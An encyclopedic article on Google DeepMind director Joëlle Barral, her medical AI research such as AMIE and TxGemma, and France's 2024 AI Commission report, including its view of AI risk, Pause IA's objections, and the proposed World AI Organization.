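# Joëlle Barral and France's AI Commission before the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

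## Who Joëlle Barral is and how the Commission worked

Joëlle Barral is an engineer in Paris who directs research at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. She has spent most of her career in medical technology, working first on magnetic resonance imaging, then on surgical robots, and now on AI for healthcare. From September 2023 to March 2024, she sat on the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle (the Commission), a fifteen-member body that the French government asked to advise on how the country should respond to the latest wave of AI.

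The Commission delivered its report, "IA : notre ambition pour la France", on 13 March 2024, eleven months before governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. It advised the government on how much to spend on AI, how seriously to take warnings of human extinction, and what sort of international body should oversee the technology. One of its two chairs, Anne Bouverot, later prepared the summit for the French president. The report is therefore fair evidence of what France's official advisers thought about AI risk before the summit, though it is harder to tell from it what any single adviser thought.

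### Barral's career

Barral entered École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, in 2001, according to *Patrons*, the school's page on its supporters. After a degree in mathematics and physics, she moved to Stanford University for a master's and a doctorate in electrical engineering. Her doctoral thesis, *In vivo high-resolution magnetic resonance imaging* (Barral, 2010), dealt partly with a trade-off in scanning skin. A stronger magnet yields a stronger signal, which allows finer detail, but it also lengthens T1, the time tissue takes to recover its magnetisation after a radio pulse, and this reduces the gain. Barral measured T1 in skin at 1.5, 3 and 7 tesla and found that the longer T1 offset only a little of the gain from stronger magnets.

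After her work on skin, Barral joined HeartVista, a Stanford spin-off, where she developed MRI software for assessing diseased heart valves and hearts with a poor blood supply. This account comes from her fullest biography, by the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research. Stackforce's *Joëlle Barral*, an automated copy of a career profile, adds that she was HeartVista's first employee and stayed from 2011 to 2014.

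In 2014 Barral joined what is now Verily, the life sciences company in Google's parent group. Some biographers write that she joined Google that year, since Verily began as a group inside Google. There she worked on Verb Surgical, a robotic surgery company that Johnson & Johnson (2015) announced on 10 December 2015 as a joint effort with Verily. Verb aimed to combine surgical robots with machine learning, so that software could support the surgeon's judgement during an operation. The conference organiser RAISE Summit says Barral "spearheaded" the venture, while the Prairie Institute counts her among the team that started it. Verb's first chief executive was Scott Huennekens, a medical device executive. Verily left the partnership after four years, when Johnson & Johnson bought out its stake in a deal that MedTech Dive expected to close in the first half of 2020. Barral later served as Verily's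 software lead and head of its surgical division.

The dates of the next two moves are less certain. According to Stackforce, Barral joined Google Research in Paris as an engineering director in April 2022 and moved to Google DeepMind in November 2023. The institutional biographies, including the one on the World Health Summit's *Joëlle Barral* page, confirm the current post, Senior Director of Research & Engineering, but do not give its starting date. If November 2023 is right, Barral changed laboratories within Google about two months into the Commission's work. In February 2024, a month before the Commission reported, Google opened a Paris research hub that housed teams from both laboratories (Google, 2024).

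Healthcare is only part of Barral's current job. According to the Prairie Institute, she leads researchers and engineers across Europe and North America, whose work includes theory and experiments on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Most of the argument about catastrophic risk concerns these models.

### What the government asked for

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, launched the Commission, at first called the Generative AI Committee, on 19 September 2023, three weeks after promising it at a gathering of French entrepreneurs. Its members had six months to propose changes to France's 2018 national AI strategy, according to the announcement, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023). The announcement listed three needs, which were more training, more investment in French innovation, and regulation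 suited to each sector to guard against abuses. Although these included regulation, the stated purpose was to put France at the forefront of AI, and the prime minister's office wrote of a "battle for sovereignty" that France could win only by mastering the algorithms.

Generative AI, the term in the committee's first name, means systems that produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the English edition of the report, explains text generation with an unfinished sentence, "France is a major". The model splits the words into small units, or tokens, and uses what it learned in training to assign a probability to each possible next token ("country", "center", "player"). It picks one, adds it to the sentence and repeats. The Commission concludes that such models do not understand the meaning of words, and that human readers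 supply all of it. The description of the mechanism is far from enough to support that conclusion, but the Commission's practical warning that fluent answers may be false holds whether or not the models understand words.

Developers train a general-purpose model, or foundation model, on very large amounts of data and can then adapt it to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. The Commission worried about who owns general-purpose models because other companies build products on them.

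The AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, sets duties for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose and leaves much of the enforcement to member states. Each country needs authorities to approve and supervise the bodies that check whether AI systems comply, and others to monitor systems already on the market. The EU had already made the main choices by the time the Commission reported. Bouverot told members of parliament that month that the task now was to apply the Act as simply and sensibly as possible.

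### The members

The fifteen members included the two chairs. The prime minister's office listed them with these posts:

| Member | Post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist specialising in innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President, Conseil national du numérique (a national advisory council on digital affairs) |
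| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google ("directrice scientifique chez Google") |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor and adviser to the culture ministry on copyright |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Decathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI (no employer given) |
| Yann Le Cun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
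| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral |
| Cédric O | Consultant and former minister for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director, Prairie Institute |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres (a trade union for managers) |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

Five of the fifteen members held posts in companies, and three of those five (Barral, Le Cun and Mensch) worked for developers of general-purpose models. Critics later accused the Commission of conflicts of interest. In the launch announcement, Bouverot had argued that members from technology, economics, culture and regulation would produce better proposals by comparing their views. The members included a trade unionist and several academics, but none had a listed post in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced systems from causing serious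 harm. That may reflect the question the government asked as much as the people it chose.

### Hearings, plenaries and money

Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the members. The full group met on Fridays at the Collège de France, the Paris institution where Aghion teaches, and held 23 plenary sessions in just under six months. The Commission lists 600 hearings among its key figures, but the number seems to refer to people. When the two chairs appeared before parliament's office for science and technology, Bouverot said that more than 600 people had been heard (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). That is about 26 people per plenary, so smaller groups presumably heard most of them. Another 200 people or organisations approached the Commission unprompted, and about 7,000 members of the public contributed through Agora, a consultation app.

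The Commission also did a good deal of its own research. Aghion told parliament about a new study that followed a large sample of French companies for three or four years. In it, companies that adopted AI created more jobs than they cut, though administrative and marketing jobs appeared to decline where companies used AI for that work. Companies that adopt AI early may have been growing anyway, which makes the result less reassuring. Bouverot said the members regretted not having dealt better with AI's environmental impact.

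The French Artificial Intelligence Commission made 25 recommendations, at a cost to the state of about €5 billion a year for five years. It put that at 0.3% of total public spending. The costs in its table add up to €27 billion over the period, or nearly €5.5 billion a year. Either figure is a very large increase on the around €3 billion of public money that Aghion told parliament France had so far committed over eight years.

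The largest item is €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry. It is followed by €5.5 billion for digital public services, €3.6 billion for investing in digital companies and modernising others, and €3 billion for health data and care. Governance at French, European and global level takes about 1% of the total, including €15 million over five years for the capacity to evaluate AI systems. A small budget does not necessarily mean a low priority, since chip factories cost more than rules. But evaluation needs skilled staff and computing power, and €15 million over five years does not buy much of either.

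### What can be attributed to Barral

The government appointed the Commission's members in a personal capacity, for their expertise. Barral therefore did not represent Google, and Google's positions on AI policy are not evidence of what she argued in its meetings.

The report itself isn't good evidence of that either. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission states that the members gave their "general approval" to the report and its recommendations, and that these represent a "majority consensus". A member could give general approval while disliking particular passages, and "majority" implies that some members may have disagreed. The account of the Commission's method gives no vote counts and names no dissenters.

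In its chapter on competition, the Commission names Google Cloud and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft as three companies in a position to hinder competition across the AI industry, and it asks for stronger rules against dominant firms. Barral is listed as a member at the front of the Commission's report, but the text doesn't show whether she supported that passage, argued against it and lost, or left it to others. It also doesn't show whether she supported or opposed what the Commission wrote about extinction, or had any part in it.

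There is more evidence of what some other members contributed. The Ministère de la Culture (2023) set up its own group on AI and culture and announced that Bensamoun would carry its work into the Commission, which links her to that subject, though not to any particular sentence in the report. The chairs defended the report in parliament under their own names. No comparable evidence has come to light for Barral. Her background suggests that she worked on the health chapter, but this is a guess. That chapter's proposals matter to anyone who builds medical AI, and they include ending some of the prior authorisations that researchers need before they can use health data. Without evidence of which proposals she supported, any account of her views has to rely on what she has said and published herself.

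## Barral's work on medical AI and public remarks on AI

Barral leads Google DeepMind's work on healthcare, according to her World Health Summit biography, and much of her public record concerns medicine. In May 2025 she discussed the subject with the mathematician Hannah Fry on the company's podcast, in the episode *AI and the Future of Health with Joelle Barral*. In its description of the episode, Google DeepMind presents AI as a way to improve care, fit treatment to the individual patient and reach more people worldwide, and hopes it will "bring back the joy of practicing medicine". The wording isn't necessarily Barral's.

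### Learning from doctors' agreement

One example Barral and Fry discussed was diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents that, so doctors screen people with diabetes by photographing the retina. This screening suits machine learning well because the input is a single image and the output is a grade of severity.

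It is hard to decide which grade is correct because eye doctors often disagree about the same photograph. To deal with this, Gulshan, Peng, Coram and colleagues, a team led from Google, had 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade about 128,000 images in their 2016 study, with three to seven grades per image. The team trained its model on those grades, then tested it on new images, using the majority opinion of a panel of ophthalmologists as the right answer. A model trained this way can be more consistent than any one doctor on the panel. But if most of the panel misses something and the model misses it too, the model's answer will still count as correct.

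Good test results also don't guarantee wider access to care. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google retinopathy system in clinics in Thailand and found that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs because their quality was too low. Nurses took the photographs in ordinary rooms, some of them badly lit, and some patients whose images were rejected still had to travel to a specialist. The people with the most to gain from automated screening live far from specialists, and their clinics are also the most likely to have poor equipment.

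Google France held a twelve-hour health hackathon in Paris, which SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, dates to 5 July 2025. In *Google France hosted a hackathon to tackle healthcare's biggest challenges*, Barral reported that 130 people in 26 teams built prototypes with Google's open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The winning team built a system to support decisions about cancer treatment. Third place went to AURA, an assistant that helps emergency department staff judge which patients need care first.

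In each of these projects, a clinician stays in charge and the software supplies information. Barral described AURA's advice as "instant, objective", but "objective" is hard to justify for a prototype built in a day. A triage model can inherit errors and biases from its training records, and she gave no accuracy figures for any of the projects. The post is weak evidence that the tools work, though a clinical evaluation wouldn't be expected in a company announcement.

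### AMIE

The evidence is much better for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Barral co-wrote the main paper on it, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, with Tu, Schaekermann, Palepu and colleagues. They released a first version in January 2024, while she was on the Commission, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2025.

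The team started from a general language model and trained it partly on transcripts of nearly 99,000 real consultations in the United States. Because real transcripts are often messy and cover only some diseases, the team also had the model generate conversations, with one copy playing the doctor, another playing the patient, and a third criticising the doctor's performance. The team then trained the model on the improved conversations. In use, AMIE summarises the information it has about the patient, drafts a reply, then checks and revises it.

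The researchers tested AMIE using a format from medical schools, in which trained actors play patients and examiners mark the consultation. They used 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each scenario, an actor had two text conversations in random order, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care doctors. Neither the actors nor the specialist doctors who marked the results knew which conversation was with AMIE.

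AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. AMIE and the doctors gathered about equally useful information, and AMIE diagnosed about as well from the doctors' conversations as from its own. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from interpreting the answers. If that holds up in practice, a doctor could conduct the interview and still get most of the benefit.

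The comparison gave AMIE an important advantage because it took place by text chat, the medium AMIE was built for. Doctors rarely diagnose strangers this way, and they lost everything they normally learn from seeing and examining a patient. AMIE's replies were also longer, which may have made it look more thorough and more caring. The patients were actors following a script, so they didn't forget their medication or turn up with three unrelated complaints, and a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody. The authors urged caution and said that AMIE needed much more research before anyone used it in real care.

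Later work extended AMIE from diagnosis to treatment. The podcast's show notes link to Google DeepMind's account of a 2025 study by Palepu and colleagues, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. They compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios, each spanning several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management plans to be at least as good as the doctors' overall, and more precise about treatments and tests. Actors still played the patients, but Google announced in 2025 that it was preparing a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

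### TxGemma

Barral is also an author of *TxGemma* (2025), by Wang, Schmidgall, Jaeger and colleagues, which deals with drug development, a much earlier stage of medicine. Most candidate drugs fail, often after years of expensive work, because they are toxic, don't reach the right part of the body or don't help. TxGemma is a family of open language models designed to predict such failures.

A user gives TxGemma a molecule, written as a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds, and asks a question about it. The user might ask whether the molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, how tightly it binds to a given protein, or whether it is likely to get through a clinical trial. For questions with a numerical answer, the model picks a point on a fixed scale. Older tools usually answer one such question each, whereas TxGemma handles all of them and lets a chemist ask them in ordinary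 language.

The researchers trained three sizes of TxGemma, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and tested them on 66 tasks from a public collection of drug development data. TxGemma did better than the best earlier general model on 45 tasks and about as well on another 19. Compared with specialised models, it did better on 26 tasks, about as well on 24 and worse on 16.

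So a company that cares about only one of these questions may still do better with a specialised tool. The larger limitation is that all 66 tasks use results researchers already had. TxGemma's ability to reproduce known answers it didn't see in training is useful for deciding what to test first, but it doesn't show that a drug chosen with its help would be more likely to cure someone.

### The Commission's health proposals

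The Commission's ideas about care were close to the uses Barral's projects explore. It wanted AI to give patients more individual support, and AMIE is an early attempt at something similar. To make this possible, the Commission proposed removing some of the prior authorisations researchers need for health data and having the CNIL, the French data protection authority, reply faster to the remaining requests.

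The proposals would matter far more to projects like AMIE than to those like TxGemma. TxGemma was trained mostly on data about molecules, so French rules on patient records would hardly have affected it. AMIE was trained on what patients told their doctors, and a French team that wanted to build a similar system, or check that an American one worked on French patients, would need French medical data.

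At the time, a researcher who wanted to use the national health database generally needed a favourable opinion from a scientific and ethical committee and then authorisation from the CNIL. Projects that followed one of the CNIL's standard methods could skip the authorisation. These methods suit conventional medical studies better than AI development, where a team may want to combine several sources of data and doesn't always know in advance which variables will be useful.

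The objection is that health data are unusually sensitive and a leak can't be undone. Removing names offers limited protection, since an age, a home town and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. Prior authorisation lets the regulator stop a bad project, or attach conditions to a doubtful one, before anyone has copied the data. The CNIL attached conditions in December 2023, during the Commission's work, when it allowed the Health Data Hub, the public body that gives researchers access to French health data, to keep a research database on Microsoft's cloud. It limited the permission to three years and regretted that no European provider could meet the project's needs. Without the prior authorisation requirement, it would not have had that occasion to set a limit.

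The Commission argued that France could keep protecting personal data while making it easier to innovate with them. The law gives this some support. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, removed most requirements to get a regulator's permission in advance. Instead, organisations are responsible for complying, and regulators can inspect and fine them afterwards. The regulation also allows member states to set extra conditions for health data, and France chose to keep its authorisation requirements. The Commission was therefore asking France to move closer to the usual European approach, within the limits of European law.

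Faster replies are much easier to defend than removing authorisations. They cost the state some money for staff, and patients lose nothing as long as the CNIL examines each request as carefully as before. Removing authorisations would probably speed up useful research, and delay can harm patients if a better test or treatment arrives a year late. But inspections and fines deter careless organisations only if the regulator is likely to catch them, so the case for removing authorisations depends on how well France funds that enforcement.

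### Regulation and risk

Barral discussed regulation more generally in an interview for *Shaping the Future with AI*, the first issue of FORWARD, Google's magazine about technology in Europe. The issue is undated, but the interviewer mentions that the AI Act had entered into force a few months earlier, which suggests late 2024, after the Commission had finished its work. Barral was a Google director and several questions were about the company, so she may have been speaking for her employer in some of her answers.

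Barral said the AI Act was "already influencing everything we do" and that Google had an internal programme to prepare for its requirements on documentation, testing and monitoring. She wanted Google to adapt how it met these requirements as the technology changed. She didn't call for the Act to be repealed or delayed.

Her fellow interviewee, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, was much more critical, saying the Act had not made European companies more competitive. She put the direct cost of compliance at around €300,000 for a firm of 50 people. She also proposed that a product in one of the Act's risk categories should count as compliant if the company submits its paperwork and hears of no problem within three months. Barral neither endorsed nor rejected this. She said that regulation should enable AI's benefits while addressing its risks and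 "the concerns people have", a position that supporters of either strict or light rules could accept.

Her answer was more specific about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the EU was then drafting. The Act's duties for developers of these models were due to apply before Europe had agreed the technical standards that would spell them out, and the code was meant to fill the gap. Barral thought it particularly important to keep the balance between benefits and risks in mind while writing and applying the code. Her advice was timely, and sensible, because the Act had already passed but companies and their critics could still change the code. Google, as a developer of such models, had a direct stake in the outcome.

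When asked whether a single set of AI rules could apply worldwide, Barral said, speaking for herself, "I'm hopeful." She had already said that countries needed to build "a common layer of global governance", and she thought the world would look different in a few decades if they did. The Commission had proposed a World AI Organization for a similar purpose. Barral's remarks are compatible with that proposal, but she didn't name an institution or say whether common rules should be binding.

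On European policy, she mostly talked about growth. She said the United States spent more than twice as much per person as the EU on AI research and development, and she called for better infrastructure, more training for workers, and easier movement between start-ups, large companies and universities. She said Europe had "missed the tech transition 20 years ago" but now had the talent to catch up. She also argued for more research spending because it would help people understand AI's risks and how to manage them, though she didn't say how much of the money should go to that.

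Asked next about the AI principles Google adopted in 2018, Barral said they kept the company from deploying technology that would bring harm and ruled out some uses, "like mass surveillance or weapons". She called them "real principles we live by". On 4 February 2025, a few months after the interview and six days before the Paris summit opened, Google published new principles without the list of excluded uses. Barral's description was accurate when she gave it. The change shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that no law requires it to keep, but it is not evidence of her own views on military AI.

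Nobody in the interview asked Barral about human extinction or the loss of control over advanced AI, and she didn't raise either subject. The same issue of FORWARD covered catastrophic risk in a separate interview with Anca Dragan, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment. This may explain Barral's silence, which isn't evidence that she thinks the danger is small.

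## The report's view of AI risk and the case against it

The Commission titled one chapter of its report "Should we be afraid of AI?" and began its answer with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, replied with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). Much of the disagreement is about AI that had not been built in 2024 and how much a government should do about it in advance.

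### Three classes of risk

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission sorted the risks of AI into imperfection, malicious use and systemic risk. Imperfection covers the mistakes AI systems make without anyone intending harm. For example, a chatbot may give a fluent but wrong explanation of how a car works, and an American lawyer relied on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The Commission expected technical progress to remove some of these faults but not others, such as those caused by biased or false training data. It therefore wanted careful evaluation and supervision in sensitive fields such as healthcare and law enforcement.

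The commission likened criminals who forge messages with AI to the robbers who started using getaway cars a century ago. It saw no sign that AI would give cybercriminals a permanent advantage, as long as defenders adopted the same tools. It thought that generative AI made physical, chemical or biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did.

The report cited a single study for its claim about weapons, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation (2024), and that study can't support the whole claim. The researchers had teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. This is useful evidence about planning a biological attack with the models of 2023, but the researchers didn't study chemical weapons, or whether a model helps someone carry out a plan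 in a laboratory.

Systemic risks affect society as a whole. The Commission thought mass unemployment unlikely, though it expected some professions to change a great deal or disappear. It was more worried that a few countries, companies and individuals would control the most advanced systems, and it wanted industrial and competition policy to prevent this.

On existential risk, the Commission wrote that no AI could yet outperform people at every task, let alone threaten humanity. Such prospects were hypothetical and might never materialise, so they could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But they did call for vigilance. The Commission concluded that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, so that it could spot new risks early, and that it needed institutions able to respond to them.

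### The case for calm

The Commission supported its "no" with historical examples. When railways were new, some people feared that the speed of trains would blind the passengers. They were wrong, but railways did cause serious accidents that public authorities had to deal with. In 1900, people worried about electrocution in the street. The Commission was arguing that a society can respond to a technology's real dangers and still use it, not that people who fear new technology are always mistaken.

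It added that there would be many AI tools with different risks. A tool for doctors needs different precautions from one that places advertisements, so a single attitude to AI, whether fearful or enthusiastic, makes little sense.

The comparison works less well for extinction. Engineers made railways safer partly by studying crashes, but people can't count on learning from an existential disaster, because it would allow no second attempt.

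In a later chapter, however, the Commission said France should prepare for an AI smarter than humans. It expected machines to gradually surpass people in more and more areas, though the timing was uncertain. Models would learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world. By the end of the decade, AI would probably be helping people with every task. Robots would take longer, because machines often struggle most with the things people find easiest.

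The Commission's position depends heavily on AI improving "gradually". If it does, a country that tests each new model can notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak, and tighten the rules before it becomes strong. This is the best argument for the Commission's position, since it lets France keep the benefits of AI while watching for dangers. But the Commission offered little evidence that the steps will be small enough for governments to keep up, or that the tests will work.

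The report's tone was not unusual in French politics. Before the Paris summit, the deputy Sabatou and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin reported on AI for parliament's science office. They also thought that fears of AI were not always justified, and they attributed those fears, along with some excessive hopes, to AI's strong presence in science fiction.

### The AI Act

The Commission emphasized that AI consists of many tools with different risks, which fits the AI Act's risk-based duties. It accepted that approach and wanted clear standards so that companies could tell what the law required of them. It also wanted several competent supervisors. Using several makes sense because an office that already regulates medical devices knows things about medicine that a new AI authority would have to learn, but a company whose product crosses several fields may have to deal with several offices.

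Bouverot told OPECST, parliament's science office, that applying the Act would require technical understanding. She wanted discussions with researchers and companies, as well as good, independent public research to support the regulators.

General-purpose models are harder to regulate by use, because the same model can draft an advertisement and answer questions about viruses. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their developers and adds more for those with the most capable models.

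The Act has been in force since August 2024, but it applies in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to take effect the same month. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The French Commission had been right to ask for clear standards, since the lack of them has delayed much of the protection the Act was meant to provide.

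### Pause IA's objections

Pause IA had 14 experts review its counter-report, which makes mistakes less likely, but the group exists to argue for a pause and isn't neutral. Its two main charges about the substance were that the Commission ignored research on AI safety and judged the danger only by what AI had been able to do so far.

The Commission's report cites the wrong document in one of its footnotes. The report says that 60 experts and famous people signed a declaration in spring 2023 that preventing human extinction from out-of-control AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics or nuclear conflict. This describes the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published on 30 May 2023. But the footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, another American organisation, published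 in March 2023.

The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while the May statement didn't ask for a pause. Hundreds of people signed the statement and thousands signed the letter, so the figure of 60 fits neither. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter. A reader who followed the footnote would find a demand for a moratorium, and could easily miss that the heads of three leading laboratories had themselves warned of extinction.

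No recommendation depends on this mistake. But it is about the best-known warning in the field and appears in the opening lines of the chapter on fear, which suggests that the Commission hadn't looked at that warning very closely.

The Commission gave safety research some attention, so the charge that it ignored the subject is too strong if taken literally. Its table of risks includes biosecurity, cyberterrorism, "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", which presumably means dangerous conduct that a system's developers didn't plan. It cites research showing that people can get around a model's safeguards by training it further. It also wanted France to evaluate advanced models and its proposed World AI Organization to review the state of knowledge about AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.

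However, the Commission listed critical emergent behaviour in its table without explaining how it might arise or what could prevent it. It did not discuss alignment, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, in that chapter or the one on superhuman AI. This is the part of the field most relevant to anyone worried about extinction, so Pause IA was right that something important was missing.

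The charge about past capabilities is also partly right. The Commission did look ahead, forecasting machines that would surpass people in many areas. But the dangers it listed for that future were already familiar in 2024: information bubbles and manipulation that weaken democracy, workers who feel out of place, and a few companies that take most of the profits. It left out the possibility that people might lose control of the machines.

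### Conflicts of interest

Pause IA also accused the Commission of conflicts of interest. The general worry is reasonable, because developers of general-purpose models could lose money under strict rules and gain it from public investment, and three of the fifteen members worked for such developers. The government listed a fourth member, the former minister Cédric O, as a consultant, but French media reported in 2023 that he was also an adviser to Mistral and owned shares in it.

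The charge against Barral is much weaker. Pause IA inferred a possible bias from her employment at Google and cited nothing she had said or done. Her job is a fair reason to ask questions, but working at a large AI company doesn't reliably indicate what someone thinks about extinction. Hassabis and Yann Le Cun both led AI research at very large companies with similar commercial interests, but they took different positions. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the May 2023 statement. A few weeks later Le Cun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and later a member of the Commission, told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

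When the Commission was launched, before Pause IA made its complaint, Bouverot defended the inclusion of industry members by saying that a mix of fields would produce better proposals. The mix may well have helped, but expertise doesn't remove a financial interest. She showed some concern for independence before parliament, where she said France needed places for research and public debate on the risks of AI. She pointed to a new institute on AI and society that was fully independent of the big technology companies. Université Paris Dauphine and the École normale supérieure, whose board she chaired, had founded it.

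The Commission's proposals on competition are a better test of whether companies controlled its work, because companies in control would have been unlikely to ask for tougher rules against themselves. Aghion, who co-chaired the Commission, told OPECST that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, the rental of computing power over the internet. He wanted to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restrains dominant online platforms, to every stage of producing AI.

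Aghion's reasons were economic. Digital technology raised American growth in the late 1990s, but in his account the most successful companies then grew so large that they discouraged innovative firms from entering the market, and growth stagnated. He expected the same to happen with AI if those companies controlled access to the data and computing power that new AI firms need.

These proposals are good evidence that Google didn't get its way on competition, but much weaker evidence about the other companies with people on the Commission. The Commission wanted public support for open models and judged them not significantly riskier than closed ones. Meta and Mistral had both opened some of their models, while Google, as the Commission noted, no longer published its own openly. The Commission also proposed a €10 billion investment fund, €3 billion of it from the state, and a tax credit for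 training models, both of which could benefit a French developer like Mistral.

That doesn't show that anyone acted improperly. Aghion gave several ordinary reasons to favour open models, such as that outsiders can inspect them and that new companies can build on them without paying to train their own. The competition proposals don't settle whether there was bias about extinction either, because a company could dislike the advice on cloud computing and still welcome official advisers telling the public not to be afraid.

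### Planning for AI that does not exist yet

The main disagreement is over whether policy should prepare for capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The Commission wanted to concentrate on existing risks and watch for new ones. Its critics thought it might be too late to act by the time a test revealed the worst dangers.

The Commission had a serious case. Rules written for hypothetical machines may easily restrict the wrong thing, and new rules usually burden small companies more than Google. Officials who focus on the risk of extinction may also neglect hiring systems that already discriminate. But the Commission also cited a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 68% of French people thought AI development should pause. It presented this as a sign of how frightening talk about AI shapes opinion, and didn't examine whether the public might have good reasons for wanting a pause.

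Some of the Commission's own arguments support its critics. It complained that France and Europe had regulated digital technology too late, and Bouverot told parliament that the country had been slow to notice the risks of social networks and shouldn't repeat that mistake with AI. A government that wants to avoid being late again has to act before all the evidence is available.

The Commission also planned for benefits that nobody had seen. It estimated that AI could raise France's annual output by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years, and used such gains to justify a large public investment. This estimate did have some basis in the effects of electricity and earlier digital technology, whereas there is no comparable record for human extinction. But the lack of past cases only makes the risk of extinction hard to estimate and doesn't show that it is small.

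The Commission argued that restricting open models would not reduce the risk of disinformation or fake images, because models that could produce these were already all over the internet. That is a good argument about abilities that have already spread, but it fails for a new and more dangerous ability. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the decision whether to restrict it has to come before publication.

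The evidence a government needs before acting depends on what it plans to do. A long pause in AI development would be very expensive and would need strong evidence. Skilled evaluators cost far less, take years to train, and would be useful even if the fears of extinction proved wrong, so the Commission was right to ask for them. But the sum it set aside for evaluation seems too small if France is to rely on evaluators to warn it of new dangers.

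### How the judgements look in 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, but that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The Commission's view of biological weapons has become harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This doesn't prove that the models would have helped, but developers were no longer willing to rely on a test that found no significant benefit, as the Commission could in 2024.

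On loss of control, the Commission was right that the AI of its day would not end humanity, and a similar judgement was still defensible in 2026. METR (October 2026), a group that evaluates advanced AI, judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at Anthropic to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

The Commission had reassured its readers on much the same grounds, but this kind of reassurance gets weaker as models improve. Its approach therefore depends on evaluators noticing new dangers in time.

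## What the Paris summit and French policy took from the report

The Commission wrote several of its proposals with the Paris summit in mind, but its report did not prompt the summit. President Emmanuel Macron decided to hold it after the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Bouverot told deputies on 5 February 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Bouverot, one of the Commission's two chairs, was by then organising the summit as the president's special envoy. The Commission's largest international proposal was supposed to be put into practice there.

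### The World AI Organization

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI. It thought them too scattered, and none produced binding rules. It therefore proposed that countries found a World AI Organization by treaty at the summit.

States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats. The other half would go to individuals from four colleges, representing research, companies, private bodies that serve the general interest, and "territories", which presumably means local and regional authorities. If the colleges were equal in size, companies would have an eighth of the seats. States would pay half the budget, and the other participants would pay the rest. An executive of at most ten people would run the organisation.

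The Commission gave it three tasks:

- set binding standards for AI systems, including how to audit them
- assess what is known about AI and its effects, on the model of the UN's climate panel
- choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit, such as AI tools for the environment

A largely autonomous body within the organisation could handle the standards, so that members with a stake in them had less influence.

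The Commission wanted mixed membership because only states can make treaties, while private companies do much of the research. It considered copying air transport, where airlines have one organisation and states another, but feared that a few very large companies would dominate an industry body for AI.

A treaty, however, binds only the states that join it. The Commission suggested starting with a coalition of like-minded countries. Those countries could impose standards on products sold in their own markets, as the EU does, but they couldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in a country that stayed out. Most of the leading developers were in the United States and China.

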